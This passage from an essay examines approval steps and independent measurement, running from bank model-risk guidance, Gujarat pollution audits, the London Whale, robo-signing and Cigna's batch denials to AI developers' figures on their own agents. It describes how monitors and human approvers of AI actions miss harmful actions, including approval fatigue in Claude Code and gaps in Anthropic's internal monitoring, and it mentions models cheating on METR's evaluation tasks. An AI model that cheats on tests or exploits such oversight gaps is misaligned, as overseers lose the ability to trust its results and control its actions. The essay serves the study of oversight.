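That last statement has a precedent. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that independence was not an end in itself and that supervisors should judge it "by actions and outcomes". One sign of a reviewer's influence, they wrote, was a record of cases in which the bank had changed a model after a review.

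There are good reasons to put rigor first. The officers in India were equally independent of the borrowers under every pay scheme, but how well they screened depended on the scheme. The patent examiners' scrutiny declined even though their place in the organization stayed the same. A bank can give its reviewers a separate reporting line and still get no useful review from them. Banks also differ greatly, and a rule that suits a bank with hundreds of models may waste a smaller one's money. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervision also still covers pay. *Recordkeeping Requirements under Incentive Compensation Guidance* sets out separate guidance that incentive pay at banks should be compatible with effective controls and risk management.

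But the same evidence suggests that pay belonged in the definition, because pay made the difference in India. Pay is also much easier to inspect than rigor. An examiner can read a reviewer's bonus plan in an hour, before anything has gone wrong, whereas judging the rigor of a review means repeating part of it. A bank that wants to know whether its reviewers are likely to object would do well to start with the bonus plan, even though the guidance now leaves pay out.

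The new guidance also gives banks more freedom to use a model before they have fully checked it. In 2011, the agencies accepted that a bank might have to do so, for instance because it had too little data, as long as it documented this and added other controls. In 2026, they give "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to start before the review is complete, again with added controls. Some needs are urgent, but the people who decide how urgent will often be those who want to use the model, and a manager with a launch date to meet is not neutral.

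Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The agencies excluded agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text and other content, from the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, explains that both are new and developing rapidly, and says that the agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of them. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. If the packaging company were a bank, the guidance would cover neither the agent that proposes payments nor a program that compares invoices with the delivery log.

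Regulators have some reason to wait, since detailed rules for agents written in 2026 might be useless by 2028. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, grants that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing this fast, but argues that banks still have to deal with the risks. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects banks' other risk-management practices to support their use of such systems. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. The principle of effective challenge does not depend on how a model works, so the agencies could have applied it to agents and left the technical details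 for later.

Supervisors have since begun to ask about agents directly. In October, the three agencies were asking banks how they monitor and approve agents' actions and whether people remain involved in key decisions, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On November 4, the OCC published a framework, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

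According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may consider whether the people overseeing AI uses with serious consequences have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. An accountant with 29 seconds per payment would lack the practical ability, however the company pays her. One with the delivery log open, the power to refuse and five minutes per invoice would have all three, even if she earned 50 cents for every payment she closed.

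## Who measures the result

Suppose the packaging company drops the accountant's bonus and wants to know how many bad payments she now stops. Her approval log, which lists every proposal with her decision, is the easiest place to look. Say she catches 18% of the 20 wrong payments each day, slightly less than the assumed curve gave for 29 seconds a payment. She then refuses an average of 3.6 a day, so the log shows errors in 0.36% of the 1,000 proposals. A manager reading it could easily conclude that the agent is right 99.6% of the time and that the accountant stops the rest.

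The other 16.4 wrong payments also appear in the log, but as approvals. Someone who independently re-checked every payment made would find errors in 16.4 of every 996.4, or about 1.6%. Nobody could tell from the log that the company is losing $82,000 a day.

The log can also mislead the manager about whether the agent is improving. If the accountant hurried and caught only 9% of the wrong payments, the logged error rate would halve to 0.18%. If she slowed down and caught 60%, it would rise to 1.2%, and the agent would seem to have become worse.

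An independent re-check can cover just a sample of payments. Over 20 working days the company makes about 19,900 payments. If the internal auditor checks 600 of them at random, he should find about 10 wrong ones, which suggests that about 330 wrong payments went through in the whole month. The accountant refused 72 wrong payments, so her estimated detection rate is 18%. Because the sample is small, he could easily find as few as 4 or as many as 16 by chance, which would put her detection rate between 12% and 35%. Even at the top of that range, she would miss most errors. At five minutes a payment, checking the sample takes him 50 hours.

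He has to draw the sample himself and, like any second checker, get his evidence from somewhere other than the delivery log she read.

The accountant may also learn of a mistake later and keep quiet about it. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) found that a bank's loan officers left bad news about borrowers out of internal reports when it reflected poorly on their own ability. The bank routinely moved officers to other borrowers. When officers expected to be moved soon, they wrote more accurate reports and included more bad news, because a problem hurts an officer's career more if a successor finds it first. People can therefore keep better records when they expect someone else to check them.

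### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside measurer can be as unreliable as an inside one if the wrong person hires him. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year randomized trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat's High Court introduced outside audits in 1996 because it thought the regulator's inspections were failing. Each year, a heavily polluting plant had to hire a certified audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's air and water. The plant chose and paid the firm, which gave the auditor a conflict of interest despite safeguards that looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator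 could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

Auditors charged an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Auditors charging so little were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system:

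| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year 1; 35,000 to 52,500 in year 2, depending on accuracy |
| Who repeated the measurements | Nobody, until unannounced tests late in year 2 | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |

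The colleges tested the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor. They did not audit plants of this class, so none of the plants were clients they had to please. In the second year, the researchers ranked the auditors by how far their readings differed from the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

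Late in the second year, the colleges also tested plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had also reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of the plants, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because a plant that barely complies attracts less attention than one with almost no pollution.

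Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the usual system falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution in the plants under the reform, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued under the reform, where auditors put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the colleges' tests.

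Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, mainly because water pollution was lower. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the usual system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. An honest report was therefore likely to bring such action only against the dirtiest plants. Better measurement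 will not save the packaging company any money if its managers do nothing with the auditor's findings.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting accurately, and one whom the plant can replace still gains from a reputation for leniency. Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations at that point. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, though the researchers did not randomize its timing.

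Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### Banks that rate their own loans

Some regulators rely on measurements made by the companies they regulate. Banks have to fund part of each loan with their shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. From 2007, German regulators let banks use their own models to estimate how risky each loan was. A lower risk estimate saved the bank money because the loan then required less capital.

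*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically underreported risk under this system, and that banks with more to gain did so more. An earlier version of the paper put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so if a bank predicted that 15 borrowers in 1,000 would default, about 20 to 25 did. The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their models showed.

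Software does not solve the problem if someone with a stake in the result supplies the inputs. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost 250,000 loan applications at a bank where a program calculated each rating only from hard figures, such as credit scores. Loan officers paid by volume still manipulated the ratings, contrary to Heider and Inderst's assumption that officers can't distort such figures. According to an earlier version of the paper, the officers entered an application repeatedly until it cleared the cut-off, and the loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. Similarly, a program that checks invoices against delivery numbers measures very little if the purchasing agent enters those numbers.

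### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on *credit derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Traders in the London office of its Chief Investment Office held positions so large that competitors nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The traders did not run the office that checked them, as Leeson had at Barings, but they supplied the prices it checked, and their unit helped develop the model that measured their risk.

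Many of these contracts trade too rarely to have a single market price. Dealers offer to buy at one price and sell at a higher one, and the unit had normally valued its contracts near the midpoint. As losses grew in early 2012, the traders began recording values closer to whichever of the two prices made the losses smaller. By March 16, they had reported a loss of $161 million for the year, which would have been $593 million at midpoint prices, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

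JPMorgan's valuation group tested whether each price was within an acceptable range, and most were. In May, an internal review defended the prices as consistent with accounting rules. Each price may have been defensible alone, but the traders were choosing hundreds of them in the same direction. The banks on the other side of the trades, which kept their own records and had the opposite interest, disputed JPMorgan's valuations by as much as $690 million. In July, JPMorgan restated its first-quarter results to include another $660 million of losses.

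The unit also influenced how the bank measured the unit's risk. *Value at risk* estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January 2012, the unit's figure exceeded its limit. By the end of the month, the bank had approved a new model, developed by an analyst in the unit, which cut the figure from $132 million to $66 million. The traders then kept adding to their positions. In May, the bank abandoned the model after finding errors in how it worked, including in spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand.

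ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors* reports that a different risk measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion in February, and that a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The projection described a very bad outcome over a year, so it may have come close to the final loss partly by luck. But chance does not easily explain why the bank accepted a new measure that halved the apparent risk and rejected another that raised it.

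The OCC, JPMorgan's federal regulator, was independent of the traders but did not catch the problem in time. *Senate report slams JPMorgan for risky trades* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that Senate investigators criticized the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly, and accused the bank of hiding losses from the OCC. A measurer who relies on reports written by the people being measured may miss whatever those people leave out.

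### AI developers' figures about themselves

AI developers build their systems and also produce most of the published figures about them. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The share matters because a developer whose models do most of the research might improve them faster than people can check them.

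Anthropic used a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, or "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew its evidence from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models then rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

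The model might inflate the 26% by overrating its own contribution, but it might equally lower the figure by missing help that left no trace on Slack. Anthropic's interests are also mixed, because a high figure may impress investors but alarm regulators. An outsider could resolve some of this uncertainty by taking a random fifth of the rated tasks, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings, and having people who don't work for Anthropic rate them again.

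Anthropic published figures on its monitoring at the same time, and they have the same gap as the accountant's log. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents work on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time, and that a monitoring program checks every action before it takes effect. In August, the program analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, for a total of over 21,000, which includes only the actions it caught. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. It may catch some of what the first monitor missed, but a harmful action that neither recognizes would appear in both sets of records as normal work.

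Measures of the same thing can also differ widely. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses a figure that put the increase in staff productivity from the Claude Mythos model at fourfold. Its author guessed that AI was speeding up the work by a factor of about 1.55, though he had little confidence in the number. He thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would put it nearer to 1.5 than 4.

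Even an outside measurer has to choose a scoring rule. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

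The rule for counting cheating can change the result substantially. Suppose a model tries ten tasks, completing four honestly, failing two and cheating on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester throws those attempts out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Someone deciding what work to trust the model with would use the 40% figure, while someone worried about what it could achieve by any means might prefer the 80% figure. METR published all three of its estimates and warned that they were not robust. A developer that had fixed the rule privately could have published only one, and readers would not have known that the others existed.

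### The case for measuring from inside

Developers have reasonable arguments for doing much of this measurement themselves, one of which is their access to evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can show what models can do, but that showing how much they speed up AI development requires evidence from inside a developer. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

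Developers also have the expertise. Their staff know which internal test was broken in March and which apparent improvement came from a bigger training budget. An outsider might take months to learn this, just as an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that auditors in complex fields might stay with a client for more than a year.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. A detailed account of why a developer's research has sped up could help competitors speed up theirs, which would cost the developer money and might make AI development more dangerous.

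These arguments support measuring on the developer's premises with the developer's data. They have less bearing on who should choose the sample, set the scoring rule and write the conclusion. In Gujarat, too, the pollution had to be measured at the plants, and the owners knew their machinery better than the auditors did.

In May 2026, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It followed this with an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. If those changes addressed METR's criticisms, they would be the kind of evidence of influence that the Federal Reserve and OCC looked for in 2011.

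From August to October, METR ran a larger study at Anthropic, using interviews and internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some of METR's caveats, including that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified, easily graded tasks and that there was disagreement within the METR team.

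Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's summary, reposted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal.

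Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He may be right, but a second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, could still read the full evidence and say whether METR's conclusions follow from it. The engineering colleges in Gujarat made a similar check when they repeated the auditors' readings.

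The study also raised the question of who decides when a developer has crossed one of its own safety thresholds. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic applies the policy itself, and McCandlish said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

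### Who can dismiss the evaluator

In Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors and could replace them, auditors reported 29% of readings falsely. METR's position at Anthropic is better in one respect, since Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it model access and free usage, which it also needs for its own research. But Anthropic invited METR in, and a developer that disliked a report could decline to invite it again. METR's willingness to publish an unwelcome conclusion is encouraging, but an evaluator that can't work without access has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

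On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators permanently inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's evaluators are to come from several organizations and have access comparable to that of employees. According to Raj, they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. On November 5, McCandlish described METR's study as separate from this plan.

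Using several organizations should help, because dismissing one would leave others that could report the dismissal. But under a voluntary pledge, the developer decides whom to admit and can withdraw access. Neither Ghaffary nor Raj mentions who will pay. A developer could give up some of this power by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the evaluators, fixing their terms at two years, and committing to explain any early dismissal publicly. It could also agree in advance to let evaluators publish their conclusions without its consent, as METR could.

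The White House accord of September 29, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is broader but has no legal force. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, to hire, pay and supervise a listed US company's financial auditor. An AI developer could give its committee the same role, so that managers who want to release a model could not fire the person assessing it. The directors would still answer to shareholders, who may also want the release.

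Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. Developers can't legally skip these audits, as they could under a voluntary accord. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee an honest audit, and it didn't in the case of Gujarat's plants. Honesty will depend largely on whether developers choose their own auditors and whether anyone repeats part of the auditors' work.

California's registry of AI auditors records who is in the business. If the state can strike off auditors who file false reports, a registry gives it some power over them that no client has. Auditors in Gujarat were certified and could lose their certification, but before the trial they still invented readings because hardly anyone went back to the plants to measure again.

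## When approval leaves a record but stops nothing

To judge an approval step, the measurer needs to know how often the approver refuses wrong proposals and how often she refuses right ones. The step is a control only if she refuses wrong proposals at a higher rate than right ones and a refused proposal does not go ahead; otherwise it only records who signed.

If the error rate is the same among approved payments as among proposed ones, approval carries no information about which payments are correct. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 payments proposed each day are wrong. An accountant who refuses 5% of them without regard to their merits will approve 950, of which 19 on average are wrong. The error rate is 2% both before and after approval.

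A refusal doesn't stop a payment if the requester can keep resubmitting it. If the accountant catches 60% of wrong payments at each reading, and the agent resubmits the refused ones unchanged, about 78% of all the wrong payments will have gone through after three tries (1 − 0.6³), assuming she reads each submission afresh. Loan officers at one bank got around a rating program in a similar way, by re-entering an application until it passed. To prevent this, the payment software should recognize a resubmitted invoice and show the accountant her earlier reason for refusing it.

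### Why the approval rate proves little

Approval software counts approvals automatically, so the approval rate is often the first figure a manager sees. It depends on three things:

*A* = 1 − *w* × *d* − (1 − *w*) × *f*

*A* is the share of proposals approved, *w* is the share that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of right proposals that the approver refuses. Many combinations of the three give the same *A*. Here are four approvers facing the same 1,000 payments, 20 of them wrong:

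| Approver | Wrong payments refused | Right payments refused | Approval rate | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 98% | $0 |
| Refuses 2% at random | 0.4 | 19.6 | 98% | $98,000 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | $100,000 |
| Careful but fussy | 18 | 22 | 96% | $10,000 |

The first two approvers have the same approval rate, but one stops every wrong payment and the other stops an average of 0.4 out of 20. A manager who thought a 96% approval rate looked obstructive might replace the fourth approver with the second and lose another $88,000 a day.

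When errors are rare, the share of payments an approver approves barely depends on how many errors she catches. If 2% of payments are wrong and she never refuses a correct one, she will approve 98% of all payments if she catches every error and 100% if she catches none.

### An approver with nothing to gain by refusing

An approval step can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a purchasing manager approves his own agent's proposals. In the first week he may open every invoice. But he shares the agent's assumptions, so he finds little to object to, and he gains nothing by refusing. By the third month he selects the whole day's proposals and approves them with one click.

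His files contain an invoice, an order, the agent's summary, his name and a time for every payment, so an inspector who checks only for missing items will find no problem. The third month's files may even look tidier than the first week's, because no refused payments are waiting for an explanation.

Timestamps might show that an approver didn't read the invoices, since nobody can read 1,000 in a minute. But a program that clicked "approve" every 29 seconds would leave the same timestamps as an accountant who read each one.

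### Planting errors to test the approver

A better test is to give the approver proposals that the tester already knows are wrong. Over a month, the internal auditor could add 50 false invoices to the accountant's queue of about 20,000. The payment software would show them to her like any others but never send them to the bank. If the accountant refuses 9 of the 50, her estimated detection rate is 18%.

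With only 50 invoices, the 95% interval for her true catch rate is wide, from about 10% to 31%. Roughly, a true rate outside this range would be hard to reconcile with 9 catches. The test is precise enough to reject a claim that she stops most errors, but not to distinguish a rate of 15% from 25%. Planting 200 invoices and finding the same catch rate would narrow the range to about 13% to 24%.

The auditor also needs the approver's rate of wrong refusals, which he can get by re-reading the real payments she refused. If she refuses 1% of the right payments and 18% of the wrong ones, she passes the test of a control, but she still lets through 16.4 wrong payments a day. Passing shows that her approval step has some effect, and the company has to decide separately whether it stops enough wrong payments.

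Airports have planted errors for years by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, partly because people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test that fills the queue with bad invoices will therefore make the accountant look better than she is, but planting fifty among 20,000 hardly changes the mix.

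The planted invoices also have to resemble the real errors. An invoice with a plausible delivery number but no matching delivery would test whether she opens the log, while one for $5 million of packaging would test whether she is paying attention at all. Someone other than the accountant and the purchasing manager should write the invoices, and nobody who might warn her should have the list.

### How often people approve what AI agents ask

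Programming agents have produced some of the best data on this problem, because many of them ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its programming agent, describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common remedy, in which the software always blocks some dangerous actions, always allows some harmless ones, and asks a person only about the rest. People then have fewer requests to review, but somebody has to sort the actions correctly first.

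Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, and most commands are probably harmless. As with the accountant, the 97% approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands people would stop.

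Anthropic ran a planted-error test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

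The early figure is well above the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse, so the prompts work as a control, though a weak one. After 50 prompts, testers refuse dangerous commands hardly more often than ordinary users refuse commands in general. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from users doing their own work. The drop fits the tired reviewer that *Oversight Has a Capacity* described as a hypothetical, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

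Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught 6 of the 116 it missed, about 5%. They had caught 13.6% when reviewing alone, so a company that expected that rate from a human approver behind the classifier would get less than half of it.

Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not destroy their own files, so people may do better on real projects. Anthropic also gives no figure for how often auto mode wrongly blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Without it, a reader can't fully judge the result, because a classifier that blocked 89% of all commands, harmful or not, would have scored just as well.

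Many users had already weakened the prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and nearly all these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

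If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The hardest cases may therefore go to users, who did worse than the classifier in the test. Users might read more carefully when they know the classifier has just blocked an action, but the experiment didn't cover that situation.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender usually supports its case with an *affidavit*, a sworn statement from someone who knows the facts. If the borrower doesn't dispute those facts, the judge can rule without a trial. The person who signs the affidavit is therefore an approver, and often the last person who could notice a mistake.

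Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In a June 2010 deposition, in a case against Maine homeowner Nicolle Bradbury, he testified that he signed thousands of documents a month. Press reports put the number at about 10,000, or roughly one for every minute of the working day. He generally did not know what an affidavit contained beyond the borrower's name and the amounts owed. He didn't check that the exhibits were attached, and he didn't sign in front of the notary who certified his signature.

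The notary's stamp was meant to be a second check, but it certified something that had not happened. The court had a complete, sworn and notarized document.

GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and other large lenders soon halted foreclosures while they reviewed their paperwork. The press called the practice *robo-signing*. GMAC described the problem as a technical defect and maintained that the facts in its affidavits were right. The Maine trial judge threw out the judgment against Bradbury and found that GMAC had acted in bad faith, because it had continued the practice after a Florida court penalized it for similar affidavits in 2006. In 2011, Maine's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" and upheld the judge's penalty.

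GMAC was partly right about the facts. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies and reported in April 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. But they found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a modified payment plan. Stephan's work would have looked different from a careful reader's only in those few cases, so he could have signed thousands of accurate affidavits in a row without anyone seeing the difference. In 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

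### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Cigna kept a list of diagnoses that justified each test or treatment. If a patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial as medically unnecessary, and a company doctor signed off. Many states require a doctor to review such denials.

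According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files; one described doing 50 in ten seconds. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

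A doctor who reviews denials without seeing the patient's file can catch the wrong ones only by luck. Cigna declined to cover a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, although the test had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his own doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

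Batch signing made it financially worthwhile for Cigna to deny small claims, even if the signature added no medical judgment. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million.

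Cigna (2023) disputed this account in a press release that July, saying that the process speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna put the number at about 50 and said that 94% of the claims reviewed this way are paid automatically. It also said that physicians can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, that most patients owe nothing extra after a denial, that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, and that savings go to its clients. ProPublica replied that its article had not claimed doctors were paid to deny claims, and that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it saved or passed on.

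Like other approval rates, the 94% does not measure how well the review works. It covers the claims that the software passed, whereas the doctors' contribution lies in the remaining 6%. Judging that contribution requires knowing how many of the proposed denials the doctors overturned and how many more they should have overturned.

Cigna's strongest defense is that the list is accurate. If so, the doctors' speed harms few patients, but their review also adds little. Any errors in the list then have to be corrected on appeal. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal. If patients with good cases appealed no more often than others, at least 95 of every 100 wrong denials would stand unless a physician resubmitted the claim.

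A congressional committee noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. That figure covers requests for approval before treatment, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it is weak evidence of PxDx's error rate.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The plaintiffs' insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors used the software. The judge rejected that reading as contrary to the plain language of the plans, because it would let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button".

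The judge had to assume at that stage of the case that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors behaved as alleged. He dismissed all the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had not had their claims denied through PxDx. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30 to let them represent 3 million people.

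### What auditors accept as proof of review

Auditors assess a control's design and its operation separately. *Design effectiveness* is whether the control would prevent or detect errors if competent people carried it out as intended. *Operating effectiveness* is whether it works that way in practice. If the company's rules require the accountant to open the delivery log only for invoices above $6,000, the design is faulty, because $5,000 frauds will pass however careful she is. If the rules require her to open it every time and she doesn't, the design is sound but the control isn't operating effectively.

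An auditor can test whether the accountant's check works in practice by asking her what she does, watching her do it, inspecting the documents it leaves, or repeating the check himself. Asking gives the weakest evidence, and repeating the check generally gives the strongest. Her signature is one of the documents he can inspect, and it shows that someone with her login pressed a button.

According to the PCAOB's first standard on internal-control audits, from 2004, a signature on a package of payment documents doesn't necessarily mean that the signer reviewed it carefully, or at all. An auditor in doubt was to repeat the check, and might also ask the signer what she looks for and how many errors she has found. If she has approved 20,000 payments and can't remember a single error, she may not have been reviewing them carefully.

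According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), inspectors often cited auditors for not sufficiently testing managers' reviews. In 46 of 309 audits, inspectors found that the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. In 39 of those 46, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. The two failures are connected because auditors who trust a company's controls check its accounts less.

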